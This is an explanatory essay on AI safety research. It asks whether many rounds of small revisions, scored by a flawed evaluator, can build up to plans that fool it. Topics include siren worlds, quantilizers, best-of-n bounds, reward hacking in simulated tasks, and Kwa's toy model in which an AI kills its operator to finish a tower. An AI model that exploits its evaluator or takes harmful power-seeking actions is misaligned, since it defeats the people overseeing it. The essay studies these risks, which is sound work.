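# Can many rounds of small, human-like revisions add up to extreme optimization?

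## Why might a search over a few human-like plans be safe, and how does repetition challenge that?

In AI safety research, a breadth-based safety argument claims that an AI system can search for plans without much danger if it compares only a few and draws them all from a source its designers trust. The danger is that every way of judging plans makes mistakes, and a search through enough plans for the highest score tends to return one that was scored wrongly. This seldom happens to someone weighing three ways to spend a Saturday, but it would almost always happen to a machine that scored every possible sequence of actions. Several writers have concluded that an AI would be safer if it planned more as people do, by choosing among a handful of sensible options.

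But people usually change something in the option they liked best and compare again, and a computer can repeat that cycle many thousands of times. Hill-climbing programs, which try a small change and keep it if the score rises, solve hard problems this way. Attackers use much the same procedure to find images that an image-recognition program misclassifies. So it is unclear whether a long series of small comparisons is safe, even if each one is.

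### One plan and one judge

Suppose Ana is planning a week in Portugal for her parents. She sketches three itineraries and shows them to her sister Rita, who scores each out of ten for how much their parents would enjoy it. Each itinerary is a *candidate*, meaning a plan, text, program or image that a planner puts forward for evaluation. Rita is the *evaluator*, but a computer program, a trained model or some part of the planner's own mind could also be one. Ana is much more likely to think of a day on the beach than a day in a motorway service station. The *proposal distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a generator, in this case Ana, produces each possible candidate, given what it starts from. A *round* consists of proposing candidates, scoring them and keeping one, and its *breadth* is the number of candidates compared, which is three here.

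Rita's marks contain errors. Some come from mood, since she read the second itinerary on a bad morning. Others come from how she judges, since she loves sea views and doesn't realize how badly their father copes with stairs. Each mark is the itinerary's true value plus an error, so if all three itineraries would please the parents equally, the one with the highest mark is just the one Rita overrates most. This is the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the highest-scored option to have a score that is too high. It arises even when the evaluator is right on average, and it grows as the search gets broader. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected error in the highest score is about 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 3.2 with a thousand, and 7 with a trillion.

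An *adversarial input* is a candidate that scores highly because of an error in the evaluator. For Rita, it might be a week of clifftop chapels, each with a magnificent view and two hundred steps. Nobody has to design that itinerary to deceive her; the search only has to reach it.

Ana's first three sketches are very unlikely to include a week like that. But instead of booking the one Rita picks, Ana writes three variations on it, each with one afternoon changed. Rita picks again, and they repeat this through the spring.

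### Searching fewer worlds

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave an early version of the breadth-based argument in 2014. He imagined a search through possible future worlds in which a human inspector ranks each world using values, first impressions, follow-up questions and summary statistics. Some dreadful worlds would rank very high. A *siren world* looks irresistible but contains great hidden suffering. A *marketing world* may hide nothing, but everything in it serves to win over the inspector, and it may be terrible in every other respect. Armstrong introduced siren worlds with a story about a malicious AI that designs them, but his argument does not depend on the AI, because an unlimited search will eventually reach these worlds whether or not anyone designs them. Extra checks do not solve the problem. If the inspector adds an automatic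 filter and then a deeper one, an unlimited search will return a world that passes both and still appeals to the inspector.

Armstrong's remedy was to search less, because a thousand worlds picked at random are very unlikely to include a siren or marketing world. But they are also very unlikely to include a good one, and Armstrong guessed that an inspector would have to look through at least a trillion worlds to find good ones. Inspecting more worlds raises both the expected quality of the best one and the chance of meeting a deceptive one.

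Drawing more worlds raises the chance of finding an acceptable one, but also the chance of finding a deceptive one. Suppose an inspector draws *N* worlds independently, and a fraction *a* of all worlds are acceptable and a fraction *d* are deceptive. The chance of drawing at least one acceptable world is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*, which is close to 1 − e^(−*aN*) when *a* is small. The chance of drawing at least one deceptive world is at most *dN*. In a discussion of the argument, Armstrong used *a* = 10^−100 and *d* = 10^−120, purely as an illustration, and suggested looking at 10^101 or 10^102 worlds. At 10^101, the inspector finds an acceptable world with probability of about 0.99995 and a deceptive one with probability of about 10^−19. The safe range is wide because the example makes deceptive worlds much rarer than acceptable ones. If the two fractions were swapped, any *N* large enough to make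 an acceptable world likely would also make a deceptive one almost certain. Nobody knows either fraction for real worlds or real plans.

A critic in that discussion asked why the top-ranked world should be any worse than an ordinary acceptable one. If the inspector's score has no relation to real value among worlds above some minimum standard, then picking the highest-scoring of them is no better or worse than picking one at random. The objection is sound, and it shows that Armstrong needs to assume that the very highest scores belong disproportionately to worlds that earned them by manipulating the inspector. Armstrong's reason for believing this was that genuinely good worlds are optimised for being good, and so are unlikely to be the ones that *seem* best. This is plausible when the judge is as suggestible as a person, but it is still an assumption, and it doesn't follow merely from score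 and value having different peaks.

Armstrong also suggested a way to keep the number of worlds small without giving up so much quality. In this example, 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect the future of humanity, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on, generate 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible worlds. Armstrong thought this too few to be likely to contain a marketing world, provided that none of the 25 AIs is itself trying to satisfy the inspector's criteria. Yet the set is far more likely to contain an acceptable world than 33 million random ones would be, because people chose the decisions for their importance. The condition on the AIs matters as much as the number of worlds, because if one of the AIs were building its world to please the inspector, even a set of two would be too many.

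### Degrees of the curse

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, working with Garrett Baker, criticized a type of AI design in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, marks them. The actor aims only for a high mark. A planner that can choose among *k* actions at each of *T* steps has *k*^*T* possible plans, so ten actions and a hundred steps already give 10^100. To take the highest-marked of all these plans, an AI would have to consider every plan that could fool the grader, and Turner expected it to end up choosing one of those. The problem is the same whether the plans are for making diamonds, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry.

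A known statistical remedy for the optimizer's curse is to discount very high estimates based on prior beliefs and each estimate's uncertainty. Turner agreed that this helps, but pointed out that the discount is itself an estimate. If the prior or the uncertainties are badly wrong for some plans, a search over a very wide space will find those plans.

None of this made Turner pessimistic about planning as such, because the curse comes in degrees. It grows with the number of options, and most planners look at very few. Turner's example was a researcher choosing among three directions for the next month who happens to be grumpy while thinking about one of them. That direction may lose when it ought to have won. The result is a worse month, and the researcher survives it. Turner reckoned to weigh at most three plans in most sittings, with the bulk of the work going into producing sensible ones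 to begin with, and thought it wiser for a planner to close off large parts of the space than to search them. (Turner also expected a planner that can think about its own planning to steer away from plans that would fool it, which is a separate line of defence.)

How reassuring this is depends on the shape of the evaluator's errors as well as the number of options. With bell-curve errors, the figures for Rita rise slowly, and even the winner out of a trillion options is overrated by only about seven standard deviations. An evaluator with errors like that would be hard to fool catastrophically, however many options it compared. Turner's fears about exhaustive search, like Armstrong's, depend on a different pattern, in which the evaluator is roughly right about nearly everything and wildly wrong about a few rare candidates. Considering only a few plans does protect such an evaluator, because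 they will almost surely not include the rare cases, but only if the source of the plans doesn't favor those cases. Turner remarked in passing that the plans a person considers tend to involve only small upward errors. Plans from a confidence trickster might involve large ones, even if there were only three.

### What the generator contributes

Charles Foster, who posts online as cfoster0, based the case for safety mainly on where the candidate plans come from. Foster had noticed that some people equate sampling from a generative model with searching for the input that gets the highest score. A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new things resembling them. Foster thought the two operations were very different pieces of code with very different kinds of output.

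Another participant in the exchange gave an example using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If GPT-3 writes five essays of 600 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) in praise of a company, and a program that detects positive sentiment chooses among them, the chosen essay will probably be readable and flattering. The participant expected that searching every possible string of 600 tokens for the best combination of positive sentiment and probability according to GPT-3 would instead produce something more like the word "good" repeated 600 times. A language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and it can assign far too high a probability to a bizarre text as a whole, so an exhaustive search will also find texts where it makes this error.

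The distance between the two operations is smaller than this makes it look. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the generator produces plan *x*, and *u*(*x*) the evaluator's score. Now look for the distribution of plans, *p*, that gives the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for departing from the generator. The penalty is the KL divergence of *p* from *m*, a measure, here in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The answer is

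*p*(*x*) ∝ *m*(*x*) · e^*u*(*x*).

The sampler multiplies the probability the generator gave each plan by a factor that grows with the plan's score. In this sense, even a sampler that only favours high scores is maximising something. One side of the debate accepted this but replied that the maximisation is over whole distributions of plans. Drawing a sample is therefore not necessarily a search for the single best plan.

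That reply is correct, but the formula also implies that a large enough score advantage can overcome the protection. Suppose the generator would produce some deceptive plan once in a billion tries. That makes it about a billion times less likely than a plan the generator produces routinely, but e^20.7 is about a billion, so a score advantage of 21 points is enough to cancel the difference. The generator therefore restrains the choice only while the scores stay within a modest range. Beyond that range, Foster, by another participant's account, expected mostly nonsense. That participant thought a more capable system pushed to such extremes might instead produce plans with large effects on the world.

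The online debate *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* addressed the same issue. One participant considered a classifier that scores how much any image looks like a face. If a planner could sample from all possible images in proportion to the exponential of that score, the classifier would have to be robust to every adversarial image, since some images that are not faces would receive absurdly high scores. But if the planner instead drew 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces and kept the five with the highest scores, the participant was willing to bet that all five would still be faces. Such a generator turns almost any random numbers into a natural-looking face, so it rarely produces images that the classifier would misjudge. On this view, a better generator produces even fewer of these images and also lets the planner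 draw fewer samples, because most of its proposals are already good.

The opposing participant agreed about the faces but argued that the protection has a limit. Picking the best of 10,000 applies log₂ 10,000, or a little over 13, bits of selection. If it takes *n* bits to push the generator into making an adversarial image, then a planner can safely use slightly fewer than *n*. No one in the debate knew *n*, and the participant allowed that it might be enormous. They also warned that a generator rewarded for high scores would learn to make adversarial images unprompted, so drawing only a few images would no longer be a safeguard. The participant noted in passing that one could get more out of the selection by applying it several times, but the debate did not explore how that would affect the *n*-bit limit.

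For plans, the natural counterpart of the face generator is a model of what people do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a language model on human writing, telling it that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task, and sampling a description of how this person intends to do it. (A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution instead of taking the maximum.) In the simplest case, a "human-like plan" is such a sample. One risk is that an unlucky sample may give the plan of someone who is not so good but believes they are. The aim is a distribution that one can sample many times without ever hitting a bad plan, but nobody knows how to write one down explicitly.

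Armstrong's tension between quality and risk takes a new form when a model strictly imitates people. The model will propose only what people would think of, and will make the same mistakes. It may be quicker and cheaper than a person, but to get plans better than any person's, someone has to be much more selective among its proposals or improve a decent one.

### Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has also worked on decision theory, doubted that human-scale search is as safe as this argument suggests. A planner who rules out most possible plans still maximises over the rest and may find an adversarial one among them. Dai observed that people plan in this restricted way, yet fairly often fall for scams and invent or join cults and wild ideologies.

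Turner answered that most of these cases involve an adversary who had refined the scam or doctrine until it persuaded people, so the victim's own search was not to blame. Dai agreed that this fits some cases but thought that many destructive religions and philosophies began with people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner then raised an estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but still held that an AI that searches exhaustively, or whose goal is high marks from its grader, faces inputs far worse than any of these. Turner had also asked for a quantitative estimate of the risk from a restricted search, but neither of them had one.

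Dai's last argument in the exchange was about a whole society's searching rather than an individual's. Suppose dangerous thoughts are common enough that individuals, with their limited searching, find them often enough to trouble a society. To be as competent as a human society, an AI may have to search as much as all its members combined. It would then find dangerous thoughts about as often as the society does, and more often if they are denser in unfamiliar territory.

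The risk is very different for a society than for one person, as some invented numbers show. If one idea in a million is dangerous in Dai's sense, someone who seriously considers three new ideas a day will meet a dangerous one about once in nine hundred years, and can reasonably treat the risk as negligible. Ten million such people will meet thirty a day between them. Those ideas reach thirty different people, and neighbours may talk a few of them out of theirs. One AI doing the same amount of searching would submit every idea to the same evaluator, with the same blind spots. So Dai's comparison, if anything, understates the AI's risk. It remains uncertain whether competence requires so much searching. Turner and Foster would say that good habits of thought replace search, as a good face generator does, but here too no one in the debate had measured how much.

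*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, discusses when an AI system will exploit a flawed helper, such as another model that evaluates it. Exploitation is more likely when the helper's output is the training signal for the main system, and less likely when the main system's goal is largely independent of that output. It also depends on the main system's ability, including the computing resources it has for developing an exploit. A search that considers only a few plans at a time can still use a lot of computing over many rounds.

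### The repetition objection

Even a planner much smaller than a society can search a great deal by working on one plan for a long time. A *refinement loop* is a series of rounds in which each round's candidates are revisions of the previous survivor, and Ana and Rita have been running one since the spring. By the fortieth round, clifftop chapels, lighthouses and a castle have replaced the beach, the port cellar and the afternoon in the botanical garden, and the father has about four thousand steps to climb. Each change added a view and a staircase, but Rita counted only the views. She never looked at more than three itineraries at a time, and Ana never proposed anything odder than swapping one afternoon for another. Yet the resulting week would not have been among the first thousand Ana might have written at the outset.

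Repetition alone increases the risk no faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. If Ana discarded each winner and started again, two hundred rounds of five itineraries would be a thousand independent draws, and the chance of meeting a deceptive one would still be at most *dN*, with *N* equal to a thousand. In a refinement loop, the fraction *d* can itself change, because each survivor alters what comes next. If each round has *n* new candidates and *d*ₜ is the deceptive fraction of likely proposals in round *t*, the chance of meeting a deceptive plan is at most *n* times the sum of the average values of *d*ₜ over all the rounds. The arguments of Armstrong, Turner and Foster give reason to think *d*₁ is tiny, but they don't support any estimate of later values such as *d*₄₀.

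A narrow search can find the best of a very large set of worlds if the scores have a simple structure. Suppose each of Armstrong's 25 decisions is a switch, and the inspector's score for a world is the sum of a separate contribution from each switch. The planner starts from any setting, flips the first switch, keeps whichever of the two worlds scores higher, and moves on to the next switch. After 25 rounds of breadth two, and only 26 scorings, it has found the highest-scored of all 33,554,432 worlds. With 400 switches, it needs 401 scorings to find the best of about 2.6 × 10^120 worlds, enough to include a few deceptive ones even at the rate of one in 10^120 that Armstrong used for illustration. If deceptive worlds score highest, the planner ends up in one of them without ever comparing more than two worlds at a time.

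Assuming that each switch contributes separately makes a deceptive world easier to find. Suppose instead that only one combination of all 400 switches deceives the inspector, and that every other combination is marked accurately. Then flipping switches one at a time gives the planner no clue about which combination is deceptive, and its chance of reaching that combination is no better than before. Real evaluators must fall somewhere between these extremes.

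Stated in full, the repetition objection has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A limit on breadth does not limit the number of rounds. A planner who never compares more than three plans at once can do so ten thousand times. This is true by definition.
2. In a refinement loop each round starts from the last survivor, so the proposal distribution shifts as the survivors change. This is also true by definition, although only measurement can tell how large the shifts are.
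3. Some of the evaluator's errors stay the same from round to round, so that a revision which exploits one of them keeps its advantage and later gains add to it. This is an empirical premise, for evidence to test.
4. A path of small changes leads from an ordinary plan to one that fools the evaluator badly. The score rises, or at least does not fall, along the way, and the generator proposes the necessary changes often enough for a small round to catch them. This too needs evidence.
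5. The generator does not undo the gains. Many generators may exert a *restoring pull*, a tendency for their revisions to drift back toward their typical output, and selection has to outrun it. Evidence must decide this as well.
6. Therefore, after enough rounds, the final plan can owe a very high score to the evaluator's errors, and it need not resemble anything that the generator would write in one go. Trust in the generator's first drafts does not extend to it.

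A defender of narrow search can reasonably argue that if every revision is the kind a sensible person would make, then a sensible person could have reached the final plan by thinking for longer, and people do not usually consider long thought dangerous. Turner cautioned Dai against describing step-by-step, reflective planning as maximisation over a smaller set, because that description hides how such thinking works and what it leads to. The objection from repetition does not depend on that description. It requires only that something scores the revisions and that the best one survives. The comparison with a sensible person is reassuring over forty revisions, but there is little human experience of forty thousand revisions scored by the same judge, because people get tired, show the draft to somebody else, or check the plan against the real thing.

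The empirical premises could fail in ordinary ways. If mood were Rita's only source of error, an itinerary that won because she was in a good mood would lose its advantage when she marked it again, and after forty rounds the parents' week would be, if anything, slightly better than the first draft. The stairs accumulate because she overlooks them every time. Ana's habits might also limit the stairs, since if she likes a day on the sand and puts one back whenever she rewrites the week, the plan may never include more than two or three chapels. Rita might also forgive any number of steps on one afternoon but notice at once if there were steps two days running. The dreadful week would then still exist, and Rita might still give it ten out of ten if she saw it complete, but no series of single swaps that she approves along the way would lead to it.

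## How much selection can many small rounds add up to?

Suppose some series of swaps ends in a dreadful week even though Rita approves each swap. How strongly each round selects and how the rounds combine then determine how far forty rounds can take Ana from anything she would normally write. Both can be calculated in simple models, where a small breadth limits the total selection very little.

### Measuring selection

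Selection makes some plans more likely than the generator alone would make them, and others less likely. KL divergence measures the size of this shift. For each plan, divide its probability with selection, *p*(*x*), by its probability without selection, *m*(*x*), and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The average of these logarithms, over the plans that selection delivers, is

KL = Σ *p*(*x*) · ln[*p*(*x*) / *m*(*x*)].

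The KL divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. If an evaluator throws out the worse half of the plans, each remaining plan becomes twice as likely, and the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At 5.9 nats, the selected plans are typically about 370 times as likely as they would have been without selection. The KL divergence doesn't depend on whether the evaluator selects for the right thing. A perfect evaluator that selects only for pleasing Ana's parents and a bad one that selects only for stairs could both reach 5.9 nats.

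The simplest way to select is *best-of-n*, which means drawing *n* independent candidates from one distribution and keeping the one with the highest score. To find its KL divergence, replace each candidate by its rank *u*, the share of the generator's output that scores lower. A single random draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of *n* has a rank with density *n* · *u*^(*n*−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

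KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that no two draws are the same. If the generator is a fair coin and the evaluator prefers heads, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, however many flips there are, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every possible output is improbable, as with long texts. But it was much too high, even at about 20 candidates, when Beirami and colleagues asked a Google language model for the capital of France.

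Suppose a planner has 1,000 evaluations. If it uses them all in one round, the KL divergence is at most ln 1,000 − 0.999, or 5.9 nats. It could instead run 500 rounds, each time writing two revisions of the current draft and keeping the better one. Each round gives at most ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats. The probability of a series of drafts is the product of the probabilities of each draft given the one before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL divergences of the rounds add up (the *chain rule*). The maximum for 500 rounds is therefore 500 × 0.193, or about 97 nats. A single round would need about 2.4 × 10^42 candidates to reach the same maximum.

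| Rounds | Candidates per round | Ceiling on KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 36 |
| 100 | 10 | 140 |
| 200 | 5 | 162 |
| 500 | 2 | 97 |

For a fixed number of evaluations, the upper limit on total selection is highest with five candidates per round. A designer who restricted a planner to five options at a time for safety would accidentally have chosen the number that allows the most selection.

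Beirami and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for a language model that writes a text in blocks, drafting each block *n* times and keeping the best draft before moving on. The bound is the number of blocks times the best-of-*n* formula. They point out that this procedure in effect scores exponentially many complete texts, although it compares only *n* blocks at a time.

Later revisions to a plan can overwrite earlier ones, whereas a text written in blocks keeps every block. The 97 nats are therefore a ceiling for the full series of 500 surviving plans, and the final plan may carry much less. If every revision replaced Ana's entire week with an unrelated one, the last winner would carry only the 0.193 nats from its own round. Small edits can also fall short of the ceiling within a round. If the generator can produce only two edits, both equally likely, the better of two draws yields 0.13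 nats instead of 0.193. The number of possible plans limits the final plan too. If there are only a million, all equally likely without selection, it can carry at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

### The quantilizer guarantee

KL divergence is an average, and someone worried about a rare disaster needs a limit on the worst case. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave such a limit for quantilizers. Picking from the top fraction *q* of the trusted distribution makes each plan in that fraction 1/*q* times as likely as before and rules out the rest. Any bad outcome is therefore at most 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted distribution, no matter how wrong the scores are. If Ana writes a clifftop week once in a million tries and Rita gives it ten out of ten, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth will pick it once in a hundred thousand.

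The same reasoning limits expected harm. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, picking from the top 10% causes on average at most ten times as much harm as following the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. No other strategy that keeps to such a limit does better.

The version for costs needs a further condition, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) spells out. The guarantee holds if the hidden part of a plan's value, meaning whatever the score leaves out, can only be a loss, or at least can't be a very large gain. Otherwise the trusted distribution may look harmless on average only because some plans' large hidden gains offset other plans' large hidden losses, and the top fraction may contain just the harmful plans. For example, if the average hidden loss is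 1 and there are no hidden gains, picking from the top tenth loses at most 10 on average. If a plan can have a hidden gain of up to 5, that limit rises to 55, and if hidden gains have no limit, there is no guarantee at all.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores: getting a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. A system trained only to raise the score exploited the flaw each time. In the hopping task, for example, the score rewarded leaning forward, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated the higher-scoring human games, did better than this system on all three tasks. Compared with a system that imitated every human game, the strictest quantilizer did clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Carey ranked whole games, so each game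 counted as one choice with one factor of 1/*q*. Picking from the top hundredth of moves at every step would have allowed a factor of 100 per move.

Best-of-*n* has the same kind of guarantee as Armstrong's worlds, since the winner is at most *n* times as likely to be bad as an ordinary draft. This is one reason why a modest *n* is fairly safe. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is as good as any method at picking responses that beat ordinary ones, provided that the evaluator usually ranks pairs of ordinary responses correctly. If *n* is too large, however, best-of-*n* starts to pick responses that exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

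Choosing *n* well doesn't limit *T*, the number of rounds. If one round can make a given revision at most *n* times as likely, then *T* rounds, each starting from the candidate kept in the previous round, can make a given series of revisions up to *n*^*T* times as likely. The factor is 3^40, or about 1.2 × 10^19, for Ana's forty rounds of three, and about 3 × 10^150 for the 500 rounds of two. A guarantee that a disaster is at most 10^19 times as likely as its baseline is worthless unless the baseline is below 10^−19. With three candidates per round, the guarantee against a disaster with a baseline probability of one in a billion becomes worthless after 19 rounds, because 3^19 is more than a billion.

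Harm can remain unlikely after the guarantee ends, and the factor *n*^*T* is usually far too pessimistic. A round multiplies an edit's probability by nearly *n* only if the edit is rare. Suppose a disaster requires forty particular edits in a row, each of which Ana would propose one time in a hundred. Rita's choices could raise its probability by about the full factor, from 10^−80 to about 10^−61, but the disaster would still be practically impossible.

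### When risk adds up and when it multiplies

Risk can multiply across rounds, as in the *n*^*T* factor, only when the survivor of one round shapes the next proposals. If each round starts afresh and ignores the survivor, the total risk is at most *nT* times the risk of a single draw. With a one-in-a-billion risk per draw, 500 fresh rounds of two draws carry a total risk of at most one in a million.

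Suppose each swap Ana proposes is equally likely to add a climb to the itinerary or remove one, whatever the current plan looks like. Each round, Rita chooses among three variations and picks one that adds a climb if she can. If Ana made forty swaps without asking Rita, about 20 would add a climb, and the chance of 35 or more would be about one in 1.4 million. When Rita chooses, a round adds a climb unless all three variations remove one, so the probability is 7/8. On average, 35 of the forty rounds then add a climb, and the chance of at least 35 is 62%.

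Rita scores 120 itineraries in this process. If Ana instead wrote 120 finished weeks, making forty swaps of her own in each, and Rita scored only the results, the chance that any of them had 35 or more added climbs would be about one in 12,000. This is much safer even though the breadth is forty times larger, but Ana has to write much more.

No single swap in the loop is unusual, and half of Ana's proposals are of the harmful kind. But suppose a disaster requires one extraordinary edit, which Ana would propose with a probability of at most one in a billion from any starting plan. Then the probability that her 120 proposals include it is at most 120 in a billion. The theoretical factor of 3^40 doesn't change this bound, because selection can only keep what Ana proposes. A refinement loop is therefore dangerous when harm accumulates from many common edits, or when early edits make a rare harmful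 one more likely.

Earlier choices can remain in force even when nobody is revising a plan. For example, a trading program might pick each day's orders from the top tenth of what human traders might do. If each order has a separate cost, the expected total over a year is at most ten times the human total. But the real danger may be a market crash that no single order would cause but 250 days of selling the same stock would. The program can make that sequence of orders up to 10^250 times as likely as it would be with human traders. This is how ordinary quantilizers can go wrong in repeated games, where MIRI acknowledged they behave poorly.

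*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses the milder version of the problem. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The paper treats the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward, which generalises repeated games where the harm from one round does not depend on the others. Under that assumption, an efficient algorithm can compute the best cautious policy, and the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the assumption excludes the market crash, and it would also exclude the combined effect of Ana's stairs if two flights on one day were worse than one flight on each of two days.

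Revision changes the baseline as well as the factor. Taylor's guarantee compares a selected plan with an unselected one from a distribution that people have reason to trust. After *T* rounds of revision, the comparison is with a plan that has gone through *T* human-like edits without any selection. That plan can be very different from one drawn from the trusted distribution, just as a document that forty colleagues edit in turn, each sensibly, can become one that none of them would have written. If the generator's edits on average leave its usual mix of plans unchanged, the baseline stays as safe as the first draft, but someone has to check that condition for each generator.

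The baseline can also move because the generator changes. In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one participant suggested asking a model only for results in the top 5% of those it has seen, then training it on its own outputs. The top 5% would improve over time, and so would the model's idea of a fairly good biologist, without anyone asking for a superhuman one. The post's author thought this was somewhat better than asking for a superhuman model directly, but was not very reassured, since there might be a continuous path from a median human to a very dangerous model. In the extreme case, where each generation reproduces only the top 5% of the last, ten generations allow selection by a factor of 20^10, or about 10^13, relative to the original.

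### Small errors over many steps

Small errors by the evaluator can add up to a large effect if they are in the same direction at every step. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) studied language models that write step by step while an evaluator scores the unfinished text. They observed that even if the ideal text is at most twice as likely as usual at each step, it can be 2^*H* times as likely after *H* steps. Guiding each step therefore takes far less computing than generating whole texts until a good one appears, but the evaluator can introduce an error at each of the *H* steps.

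In one of their examples, the task is to write a random string from the letters a, b and c without using c. An ideal evaluator would make a and b equally likely, but theirs slightly overrates any string that has just received an a. If it overrates them by 10%, the writer picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, instead of 50%, which nobody would notice in a short string. A string of 10,000 letters would have about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, whereas chance alone would typically move the count by only about 50. Relative to chance, the distortion keeps growing with the square root of the length, though much more slowly than 2^*H*.

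Rohatgi and colleagues also found that an evaluator avoids this amplification if its scores for unfinished texts are all exact forecasts of the same final score, even a wrong one. The finished text is then about as wrong as the evaluator. For other evaluators, they let the writer erase steps at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. For a broad class of errors, this prevents the results from getting worse as texts get longer. However, their method is designed to sample texts in the right proportions, unlike a loop that always keeps the highest-scored revision.

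### A hundred bits

The main reason to expect people to use refinement loops, even if broad searches are safer, is that revising a surviving candidate can take vastly less compute than searching for an equally good one from scratch. Drawing candidates until one lands in the top fraction *w* takes 1/*w* draws on average and, as Beirami and colleagues showed, yields ln(1/*w*) nats. Each further nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concluded that selecting from a generator in this way gains so little for the compute it uses that it probably can't compete with training a larger model.

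A standard example from the theory of search has a string of 100 bits, each right or wrong, and a score equal to the number of right ones. The program starts from a random string, so about half the bits are wrong. In each round it flips one bit at random and keeps the new string unless the score has dropped. When *k* bits are wrong, a flip hits one of them with probability *k*/100, so the next improvement takes 100/*k* rounds on average. Starting from 50 wrong bits, the total is

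100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 450.

The sum in brackets is the 50th harmonic number, about 4.5. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, proved that starting from a random string shortens the search by only about half a round compared with starting from a string with exactly half its bits wrong. Progress slows as the search goes on, and the last five bits take about half of the total time.

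Drawing whole strings at random until one is perfect would take 2^100 attempts on average, or about 10^30. The best of 450 random draws would have around 65 bits right. Picking the best of 450 gives a KL divergence of about 5.1 nats, while the loop reaches 69, the maximum for a space of 2^100 equally likely strings. Here the final result carries a large amount of selection, not just the path. None of this selection comes from a drifting baseline, because random flips without selection would leave the string as random as it was at the start.

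In the earlier calculation with 400 switches, each switch contributed separately to the score. Doerr and Doerr's result requires only that the score rise whenever a wrong bit becomes right, whatever the state of the other bits. The contributions can be very unequal, and they can depend on one another. This is still a strong requirement, because it rules out local optima, where every single-bit change makes the score worse even though a better string exists. The program works the same way whatever the bits stand for. If a "right" bit is one that adds a staircase Rita fails to count, 450 rounds will find all 100 staircases.

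### The brick tower

The amount of selection a plan has undergone does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa illustrated this with a toy model in which an AI builds a tower of *N* bricks while a human operator stands nearby. At each step the AI can place a normal brick, place a wobbly brick, do nothing, or press a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Before any selection, the AI places a normal brick with probability 1/4 and a wobbly brick with probability 1/4. Safety training has reduced the probability of pressing the button to 10^−20, and the AI does nothing the rest of the time. Training for competence then guarantees that the AI meets its specification. Kwa models this by keeping only the plans that succeed, in their original proportions, much as a quantilizer would.

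If the specification is easy, any *N* bricks in a row satisfy it, whether normal or wobbly. The button then has no advantage over an ordinary brick, and the operator is more likely to be safe than not until *N* gets close to 10^20.

Under a strict specification, a clumsy operator will knock the tower over if the AI places a wobbly brick. A plan that spares the operator must therefore use a normal brick every time, with a probability of 1/4 per step. Once the AI presses the button and kills the operator, wobbly bricks work too, and the probability of a suitable action doubles to 1/2. An early press therefore about doubles a plan's chance of success for each remaining brick. For a tower of *N* bricks, the odds of murder among successful plans are roughly 4 × 10^−20 × 2^*N*. At 50 bricks, that is about one in 22,000. At 65 bricks murder is more likely than not, and at 75 it is more than 99%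 likely. To keep the operator safe through a 1,000-brick tower, safety training would have to reduce the probability of pressing the button to about 2^−1000.

Kwa found similar results if the operator knocks the tower over only sometimes, or if the AI can press the button only on its first turn. In each case, one harmful action makes all later steps easier. Kwa expected this to hold for real actions that increase an AI's power, such as copying itself to a thousand servers. But Kwa called the model's assumptions unrealistic and left out human oversight and the details of how an AI chooses its plans.

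Those details matter a great deal for a refinement loop. Under the strict specification, successful 75-brick plans make up about one in 10^42 of all plans, so keeping only these takes 97 nats of selection, which happens to equal the ceiling for 500 rounds of two. A planner that drew complete plans would need about 10^42 draws to find one, and a great many of those plans would include the button. Suppose instead that the planner starts with one random plan, redraws one randomly chosen action at a time, and gets a point for every normal brick. It would have a sound tower after about 1,400 redraws. The button has a probability of 10^−20 per draw, so the chance that it ever comes up is below one in 10^16. The loop reaches the strict specification without the murder because it gets there through common edits and makes too few proposals to be likely to include the rare one. It can do this only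 because the evaluator gives credit for each sound brick, not just for a finished tower.

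## When do the rounds compound, and when do they stall?

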